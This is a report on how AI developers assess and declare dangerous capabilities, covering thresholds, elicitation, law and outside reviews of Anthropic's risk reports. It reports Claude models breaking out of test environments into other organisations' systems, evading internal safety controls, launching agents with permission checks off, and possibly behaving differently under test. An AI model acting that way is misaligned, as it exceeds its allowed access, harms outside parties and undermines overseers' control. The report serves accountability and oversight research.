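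Prosecutors decided the confession came too late to earn the treatment Bosch had received, but they gave Extreme Networks credit for its earlier investigations and for cooperating. The company paid a total of about $2.5 million, including a separate Treasury penalty. The total was at least five times what it had earned from the sales and about 0.2% of its annual revenue. The authorities might have learned of the sales six months earlier if the whistleblower had gone to them directly.

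## How AI developers assess and declare dangerous capabilities

An employee who suspects an AI developer of making a false safety declaration first has to establish what the developer declared, what standard it applied and what evidence it used. The developer writes the standard in its own safety framework, runs most of the tests itself and publishes its own conclusion.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, is more than 200 pages long and covers every stage of the process. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to everyone, with safeguards that block dangerous requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. It offers vetted customers Mythos, which has some of those safeguards relaxed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement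 for the versions that replaced them in November.

### Choosing a threat and setting the threshold

A developer starts by deciding which harms to test for. Under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic assessed risks from chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and the model itself acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Anthropic also tests whether its models can run campaigns to manipulate people, which is not one of OpenAI's three categories. If a developer doesn't track a harm, it has no threshold for a model to cross and nothing to declare when the model becomes more capable of causing that harm.

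For each threat, the developer then sets a capability threshold that triggers stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

Much depends on the word "meaningfully". Two reasonable assessors could disagree about whether a model that saves a chemistry student two days in the library has helped meaningfully. OpenAI's highest threshold for cyberattacks, called Critical, has the same problem despite its technical wording. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model meets it if, without human help, it finds previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and works out how to exploit them. A model also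 meets it if it plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a "hardened" one must be.

A numerical threshold would leave less room for interpretation, but it could be based on the wrong measure. US export rules set exact limits on chip performance, and Nvidia designed chips that fell outside them. Similarly, a developer with a threshold of 80% could look for a test on which its model scores 79%.

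Developers can also change their thresholds. Under California law, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval.

### Building or borrowing the tests

Developers can't ethically ask volunteers to build a biological weapon to see whether a model helps, so they test models on safer tasks that need similar skills. For CB-2, Anthropic used two automated laboratory-style problems. One was to model and design sequences of RNA, a molecule that carries genetic instructions. The other was to predict whether altered shells of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, would still package genetic material. A model that does badly on both probably can't replace a leading weapons scientist. If a model does well, the developer has to judge how far skill with a harmless virus would carry over to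 a dangerous one.

Developers also run tests with people, commonly by having one group attempt a task with the model's help and another without it. Suppose 20 novices in each group plan a laboratory procedure, and eight of those with the model succeed compared with five of those without it. The developer could truthfully report that 60% more novices succeeded with the model. It could also truthfully report no statistically significant effect, because a gap that small could easily arise by chance in groups of 20. A larger trial would help settle whether the model made a difference, but the developer chooses the trial's size and pays for it.

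Cyber tests can be more realistic because breaking into a test copy of a program harms nobody. Anthropic's tests included the benchmarks ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and others based on the Firefox browser and on OSS-Fuzz, a project for finding flaws in open-source software. Anthropic concluded that the model had the strongest overall cyber abilities of any it had released. This compares the model with its predecessors but does not measure how much damage a criminal could do with it.

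Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house. It also gave outside testers access to several versions of the model and says their findings contributed to its decisions.

### Getting the model to do its best

A model's score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most it can do. They can improve the instructions, give the model software tools, let it work for longer or train it further on similar tasks. They can also give it more attempts. If a model solves a hacking exercise on 20% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in five is

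1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

Both 20% and 67% accurately describe the same model. The higher figure is the better guide to cyberattacks, since an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked and can easily try again. The lower figure may be more relevant to biology, where a novice might spend weeks in a laboratory before discovering that one set of instructions was wrong.

Extra elicitation can raise a model's best result but can't lower it, so a developer that hopes to stay below a threshold has little reason to keep eliciting, especially in the last weeks before a release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is meant to correct this. Under the code, developers should put in at least as much effort as people likely to misuse the model realistically could, but they still have to estimate how skilled and patient those people are.

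Test results also depend on which version of a model the developer uses. A version with safeguards may score low because it refused to answer, and that score doesn't show what it could do if someone got round the safeguards. Developers therefore keep a "helpful-only" version that they haven't trained to refuse. Anthropic tested Mythos to measure underlying ability and Fable to measure what ordinary users would experience. It describes Mythos in one part of the card as having more permissive safeguards and in another as having none, so readers need to check which version each test used.

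Outside testers may get a version of a model that is still changing. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 and recorded its observations on 23 September, almost seven weeks before Anthropic released the model. Early testing gives a developer time to act on the results, but further training may change what the model can do. METR was unpaid. It tested the model through the interface that customers' software uses, and relied partly on a questionnaire and an interview with Anthropic's researchers. METR drafted its summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

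A model may also behave differently when it is being tested, which makes the developer's own evidence less certain.

### Comparing the result with the threshold

The table gives the main conclusions that Anthropic reached about Mythos 5.1.

| Risk | Evidence used | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | Tests run with people and automated tests | The model has this capability |
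| Replacing rare experts in developing new weapons (CB-2) | Tests including RNA design and AAV shells | The model falls short, "with some uncertainty" |
| Automated AI research | Internal benchmarks, the trend in model ability, testing by METR | Low risk, because the model remains well below human researchers |
| Campaigns to manipulate people | Simulated influence campaign, using a helpful-only version | The score was within the range for a threshold, but the result is inconclusive |
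| Model acting against its developers' intentions | Behavioural tests and monitoring of use inside the company | Low risk, previously very low |

"The test did not show it" is a weaker statement than "the model cannot do it". Part of the difference is simple chance. If a model succeeds at a task with probability r on each attempt, the chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

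A model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row. A tester who sees 20 failures might conclude that the model can't do the task, but an attacker who tries 100 times has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. To rule out a success rate of one in a thousand with 95% confidence, the tester would need about 3,000 consecutive failures. Even then, the result would apply only to the instructions and tools the tester used.

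A developer also has to decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI said in one announcement that, based on test results and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. Under that approach, doubt is a reason for more protection, whereas a developer that waits for proof that a model has crossed the threshold will treat the same doubt as a reason to carry on. Anthropic's CB-2 conclusion falls between the two, because Anthropic admits uncertainty but still places the model below the threshold.

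The manipulation result is harder to judge. Anthropic called it inconclusive because the test had become too easy to distinguish between strong models and because the targets were simulated people. Both objections are sensible. Simulated people may be easier to fool than real ones, though a poor score could still be informative, since a model that can't fool them is unlikely to do better with real people. But an outsider can't easily tell a sound objection from an excuse if the developer raises it only after seeing a high score. A developer could avoid this suspicion by publishing, before the test, which scores would count as evidence in each direction.

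Anthropic judged that the model's ability to speed up the company's own research was in line with current trends. If the trend is steep, a model can be in line with it and still be much closer to the threshold than its predecessor.

Sometimes evidence from outside the planned tests changes the conclusion. Anthropic said it raised the last risk from very low to low because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), by the end of September Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Anthropic attaches no probability to "low" or "very low" in the card's summary, so readers can see that the rating rose but not by how much.

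### Deciding on safeguards

Developers sometimes release models that cross a dangerous-capability threshold. OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, and released it the same day with stronger protections. Anthropic likewise released Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as the previous Fable, after concluding that its underlying model had CB-1 capabilities.

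At this point the developer's claim changes from "the model can't cause this harm" to "our safeguards will prevent it". Whether the second claim holds depends on how hard attackers try and how quickly the developer responds when they succeed.

The main safeguard is often a classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks dangerous requests. A stricter classifier stops more attackers but also turns away more legitimate customers, so the developer has a commercial reason to relax it. Anthropic set its cyber classifiers cautiously enough to block some harmless requests, but allowed all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which can help both defenders and attackers. It said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak (a way around the safeguards). This is another claim that rests on tests not finding a problem, and it uses a severity scale that Anthropic wrote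 itself.

Developers also decide how firmly to commit themselves. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the card, says Anthropic has only "soft committed" to particular responses when a model crosses a threshold. A soft commitment lets a developer adapt to a threat it didn't foresee, but it also makes it harder to show that the developer broke the commitment.

### Publishing the conclusion

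Developers have good reason to withhold details of weapons tests and successful jailbreaks, because those details could help attackers. But redactions can also hide weak tests or embarrassing results, and readers can't tell why something was removed. Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report, on which the September card builds, with redactions. California law allows developers to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

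The developer also chooses how to present bad news. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had sometimes worked around safety controls during use inside the company, and very occasionally started other AI agents with permission checks switched off. It put the frequency at less than 0.01% of the model responses it monitored. If it monitored ten million responses, there could have been up to 1,000 cases. The percentage is useful for comparing models, but readers also need to know how many cases there were and what happened in the worst ones. When an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw to read files beyond its test environment, Anthropic itself rated the incident low severity.

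A system card can change after publication. OpenAI (2026) added newer versions of some alignment tests to the GPT-6 Astra card on 22 September, almost three weeks after the release. A week later it added an appendix on always-on agents that use the model. OpenAI lists these changes at the front of the card, which lets readers see what it knew at release. Without such a log, a developer could replace a mistaken conclusion without readers noticing, much as companies have revised old emissions figures.

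### What the law requires

Developers began publishing these assessments voluntarily, but some are now legally required to. The main rules and commitments are two US state laws, an EU code that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act, and a set of promises to the White House.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice, safety chapter | White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
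|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | Voluntary code for meeting binding duties | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 |
| What developers declare | Safety framework, risk assessment for each new model, serious incidents | Safety framework, serious incidents within 72 hours | Safety framework, risk report for each model, serious incidents | Plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
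| To whom | The public; state Office of Emergency Services for incidents and risks from internal use | The public and the state | The European Commission's AI Office; the public gets summaries where necessary | Auditors and internal teams report to a committee of the company's board |
| Who checks | No compulsory outside audit; the Attorney General can sue | New office in the Department of Financial Services; the Attorney General can sue | AI Office, and outside evaluators with some exceptions | Auditor hired by the company |
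| Maximum penalty for a false statement | $1 million per violation, with a good-faith exception | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on the gravest risks | General state employment law | EU whistleblower directive | No provision |

California was the first US state to pass a law specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must assess the risk that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that involves certain dangers, such as weapons or loss of control, and causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries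 or more than $1 billion in damage.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires developers to publish their assessments but doesn't specify which tests to run. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that a developer must report the results and any involvement of outside evaluators, and that one already doing so in its system cards complies with this part of the law. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. *SB 53* exempts these summaries from public records requests, so the public can't compare what a developer tells the state about its most advanced unreleased models with what it publishes about the models it sells.

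Legislators weakened the checks in California's AI safety law before passing it. Earlier proposals included compulsory third-party audits, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

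A $1 million penalty is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company that the law counts as a large developer. Even if the Attorney General caught every false statement, a single penalty would deter only those worth less than $1 million to the developer. Releasing a leading model a week earlier could be worth far more. The developer would also risk accumulating penalties for several violations, lawsuits from investors and the loss of customers' trust, which may well deter it more than the fine.

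The good-faith exception is fair to a developer that tests carefully and is wrong, but it could also protect one that tests badly and believes the result. The Attorney General would have to show that the belief was unreasonable, which is difficult when experts have not agreed on how much elicitation is enough. The law can also penalize a developer for breaking its own safety framework, which may encourage developers to write vague frameworks.

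New York's law imposes similar main duties. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, she announced an oversight office that would assess large developers and report every year. The office could have more expertise than an attorney general who acts only after a suspected violation, but it has no track record yet.

In the EU, officials get more information and can impose much larger fines. A developer that signs the EU code sends the AI Office a report on each of its most advanced models, explaining the risks it assessed and the safeguards it chose. The developer should involve independent outside evaluators unless it can show that the model is similar to one already found safe, or that it couldn't find anyone qualified. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the AI Act's duties still apply to developers that don't sign. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers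 for breaking those duties or for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine for a company with €20 billion in turnover would be €600 million. The public gets less information under the code, because developers need to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risks.

### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). They promised internal controls to monitor their models, an internal team to test those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by independent board members. Mascellino reports that President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

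Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies later agreed to deadlines. They are to hire an outside auditor, form the internal team and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. There is no deadline for finishing an audit or publishing the auditor's findings. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the companies are to monitor how models behave in "critical areas" that nobody has yet defined.

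The auditor will check whether the company's controls are working. That could mean repeating dangerous-capability tests or confirming that staff followed the company's procedures. The second is closer to what PwC did at Facebook. The company hires the auditor, just as polluting plants hired their own auditors under Gujarat's usual system.

The federal government also has a scheme for examining models itself. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary process in which officials can access a model for up to 30 days and run classified tests, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Officials may be able to run tests that a private company can't, such as ones that use secret knowledge of weapons. But the White House does not plan to publish its framework for vetting models, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White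 House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). If a developer announces that the government has examined its model, the public won't know what standard officials applied.

### Protection for employees who speak up

California's law protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, is critical overall but welcomes this channel and the requirement to tell staff about their rights.

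The most obvious gap in the bill's whistleblower protections is that legislators removed contractors from them. Developers often hire outside specialists to test models for biological or cyber risks, and a specialist on a short contract may be the first to see a dangerous result. Employees the bill doesn't cover, such as a salesperson who learns that the company misreported a test, have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of law-breaking.

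New York's general employment law is broader in this respect. It covers former employees and many individual contractors, and protects people who reasonably believe that an employer's conduct is illegal or seriously endangers the public. The EU's whistleblower directive also covers contractors, and it can protect someone who goes to the press when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. But the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so it may do little for someone who tests models in San Francisco.

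An employee who reports a breach of the White House Accord could be in an even weaker position. The accord isn't law, so a company doesn't break the law merely by failing to hire the auditor it promised. An employee who reported that failure might have to show that the company had also violated its published safety framework or put the public in danger.

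## How accurate AI developers' self-assessments have been

Nobody has measured how often AI developers' claims about dangerous capabilities are wrong, because outsiders seldom see the evidence. By contrast, Galexia could download the whole Safe Harbor list to check companies' privacy claims, and the Gujarat researchers could send a second engineer to re-measure emissions from the same chimney. To check whether a model falls below a biological weapons threshold, an outsider needs the test questions, the full results and a version of the model without safeguards, all of which the developer controls. Many of the claims are also hard to prove false, because a risk wrongly rated "low" may, by luck, not lead to a catastrophe.

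Most available evidence is about whether developers kept their promises and published their reports on time. Outsiders have compared a developer's conclusions with its private evidence in a few cases, mostly at Anthropic.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect their models from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

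The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, the last company to sign, scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Some low-scoring companies mostly don't develop their own models, so parts of the commitments hardly applied to them.

A score of zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and just one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. The average score therefore doesn't mean that companies broke 47% of their promises. Companies averaged 17%, their lowest score, on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but some may have strong defences that they sensibly keep secret.

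The scores could also be too high. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published about themselves, so a company that falsely described its testing would have earned the point. The method is closer to comparing an app's privacy label with its privacy policy than to recording the data the app sends.

Few companies could show that they had kept the promises most relevant to dangerous capabilities. Only OpenAI and Anthropic published evidence that they had tested for every kind of risk the commitments named, and only those two had a confirmed channel for sharing non-public information with the government. By contrast, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models.

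### Grades and abandoned pledges

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and covers several developers that never made the White House commitments. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded the companies. The table shows some of the grades beside the earlier scores.

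| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Overall grade, 2026 | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | C+ | B− |
| Google | 77% | C | C+ | B− |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | D− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | D− | F | D |
| xAI | Did not sign | F | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | F | F | D− |
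| Mistral | Did not sign | F | F | D− |

The experts graded how good each company's safety practices were, not whether its statements were true, so a developer that runs few tests and reports them honestly will get a poor grade. The institute counts answering its own questionnaire as one of the 37 indicators. It also keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so readers can't tell how far the seven disagreed. Still, a poor grade for risk assessment is a reason to doubt a developer's assurances, because a company that barely tests for a capability is unlikely to find it.

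Even the companies with the best grades have backed away from earlier promises. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends his company's change as necessary for flexibility.

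Withdrawing a pledge doesn't make the original announcement false, just as dropping an emissions target doesn't, but anyone who relied on the pledge will have been misled about what the company would do. Withdrawing a pledge to stop work might also make self-assessments more honest. A developer that must stop work when a model crosses a threshold has a strong reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. That reason is much weaker if the developer can release the model anyway with better safeguards, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

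### Late and missing reports

Several developers have released models before publishing a safety report, or without publishing one. Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short report about three weeks later. Google explained that the first release was experimental. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and said the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its report in August. Before the report came out, an adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

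Google's and OpenAI's explanations depend on definitions the companies applied themselves, much as exporters classify their own goods. An "experimental" model can do as much harm as a finished one if the public can use it. OpenAI had a better case, since GPT-4.1 was not its most capable model, but nobody outside the company had agreed to the exception. Until xAI published its results for Grok 4, readers had only the adviser's word that the tests had taken place.

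Some developers publish very little. The Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no published safety framework. xAI had one, but it published no evaluations of automated AI research and had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

California's SB 53 has turned some of these disputes into legal ones. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, because it read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. The dispute was mostly about the meaning of a document that OpenAI had written, so a developer can apparently rely on ambiguity in its own framework to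 defend its compliance.

### METR's early reviews of Anthropic

METR, the non-profit evaluator that tested Mythos 5.2, has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's conclusions about risk, using some non-public evidence. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that two Claude models posed a very low risk of sabotage. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, was also fairly positive, saying that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

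METR was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed, but thought Anthropic's evidence did not support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, which had too few participants and answer options that were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own tests and the lack of any public reports that the model had automated research in an important field.

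So Anthropic was probably right, but its evidence did not justify its confidence. Counting false conclusions would miss this weakness, which matters a great deal for predicting the accuracy of the next assessment. If a developer relies on weak evidence when its models are fairly safe, the same methods could easily mislead it when they are not.

### The August 2026 report and misalignment

In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, as "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this rating on eight claims. For example, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment.

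METR's best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

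The reviewers' agreement with Anthropic's "low" risk rating is therefore less reassuring than it looks. The rating would still hold if much of Anthropic's case for its safeguards and training failed, but only while its models are too limited to cause a catastrophe. That becomes less certain with each more capable model, and the reviewers doubted that Anthropic would notice when it was no longer true.

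This review was also fairly limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or block its publication. It did neither, and they report that the process did not change their conclusions. But if a developer did block publication, the public might never learn that the review existed.

Anthropic has since relaxed these terms. On 15 October it announced that it was giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

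### How fast AI was speeding up research

The clearest known gap between what Anthropic told the public and what it believed privately concerned automated AI research. Its safety framework contains an early-warning threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic reaches this threshold when two conditions hold: it observes or expects its models to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly causing the speed-up, rather than growth in computing power or other resources.

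In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but "not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

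Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, so it wasn't exactly false, but it left out the uncertainty, which mattered because the estimate was so close to the threshold. A reader of the public version would reasonably have concluded that Anthropic was still some distance below the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold by then.

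METR also made its own estimate of the speed-up. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the rate of improvement on well-specified tasks at roughly twice that of March 2024 to October 2025. According to *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), a Korean summary of the work, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on an index that combines many benchmarks until October 2025, and about 29 points a year after that. This is a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI use accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, and it would not have been surprised by a true overall figure of 1.3 or 3.

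With so much uncertainty, even a careful reviewer can't tell whether the speed-up has passed a factor of two. METR's judgment therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic's was wrong. But for the same reason, Anthropic could not rule out a factor of two, although its public wording suggested that it had.

Anthropic changed its position in November. It first told investors, in the documents for its planned share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its reviews on 5 November. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already met the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

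The framework's threshold covers both observed and expected progress, so Anthropic's basis was valid. The August sentence had therefore settled little, because even if Anthropic was right that its research was not yet going twice as fast, expecting it to do so soon would have been enough to meet the threshold.

It isn't clear how much METR influenced the change. Anthropic might have reached the same conclusion without METR, as its models improved or its lawyers considered what investors needed to know.

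The case shows how self-assessment can go wrong even when a company's own experts are candid with each other. Anthropic's staff had written down the uncertainty, but the public version was more reassuring. Outsiders could have noticed the difference only by seeing both versions, which METR could do only because Anthropic gave it access. Anthropic also allowed METR to publish the criticism, and readers learned of the discrepancy within three months.

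Readers still can't check METR's work for themselves, so in effect they now rely on METR's judgment as well as Anthropic's. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* reports that Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment more than was desirable.

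### Errors that came to light during testing

Anthropic has also found factual errors in its own safety record, which are easier to judge than a risk rating. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes one that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. During that time, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on Claude. About 50,000 people had access, and they exchanged around 133 million messages and replies with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but much of the screening was too weak to stop even a would-be attacker with only basic technical skills.

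A setting intended for internal use caused the problem by turning off both the blocking and the logging. Without logs, Anthropic had no routine way to notice, and it published its February 2026 risk report while both were still off. It later had a Claude model search every message people sent in the period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from other people deliberately testing the safeguards, and 62 came from neither group.

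The gap may therefore have done little harm, although a model reviewing old conversations can miss things too. The mistake resembles that of the app developers who didn't know what their advertising code was sending. Anthropic had built the safeguards and probably believed they covered everyone. The company disclosed the error itself, and outsiders would otherwise have had almost no chance of finding it.

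Preparing for an outside review helped Anthropic uncover another error. In July 2026 the company searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and reported three cases of Claude getting into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some records from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth case. Staff found these records in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. US companies similarly found old mistakes in their emissions figures when they expected the SEC to regulate climate reporting.

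Anthropic also had to revise its explanation of these incidents. The testing company that built the exercises had mistakenly connected them to the internet, while Claude was told it was in a simulation. According to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic wrote to Congress that this faulty setup best explained the incidents and that they were not evidence of misaligned goals. It later revised the letter's account. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

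### Outside testers who found more

The British government's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour much more often. In its exercise, Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

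Anthropic found three or four incidents in 141,000 records, a far lower rate than the institute's, but the two rates can't be compared directly. Anthropic was looking for break-ins by several models, and in many of those records the model may never have reached the internet. The institute counted any unauthorised action that affected outsiders. Even so, a reader who knew only Anthropic's figures would have badly underestimated how often Mythos 5 would misbehave in the independent institute's 43 test runs.

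Outsiders sometimes conclude that a developer has overstated its model's abilities. Anthropic has suggested that Mythos makes its employees about four times as productive. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research takes this to mean that AI helps as much as if every employee worked four hours for each hour they work now. He thinks a gain that large is very unlikely. A developer that sells AI to businesses has a reason to believe in large productivity gains, so it could overstate capability when writing for customers and understate it when writing for regulators.

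### Whose mistakes become known

Most of these examples come from Anthropic because it discloses more to outsiders, so they are not evidence that it makes the most mistakes. It publishes long risk reports, shares private versions with METR and has allowed METR to publish criticism. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but none of the five companies at the bottom of the safety index did. If one of those five had misread a test or left a safeguard switched off for a year, outsiders would probably not know.

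There are also too few reviews of Anthropic to estimate an error rate. METR agreed with the company's overall rating of the risk in the 2025 sabotage report, in the February report on automated research and in both parts of the August report that it reviewed. If a quarter of such ratings were wrong and METR caught every error, it would still agree with four independent ratings in a row about 32% of the time. These four ratings came from one company using similar methods, so they are not independent and are weaker evidence than the calculation implies.

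METR also found serious faults in the evidence or presentation behind three of those four ratings. Anthropic chose to let METR examine them, and presumably took more care because it knew they would be reviewed. Assessments that no outsider will read may well be worse. But if buyers and regulators judge developers by their known mistakes, they will favour the companies that keep reviewers out.

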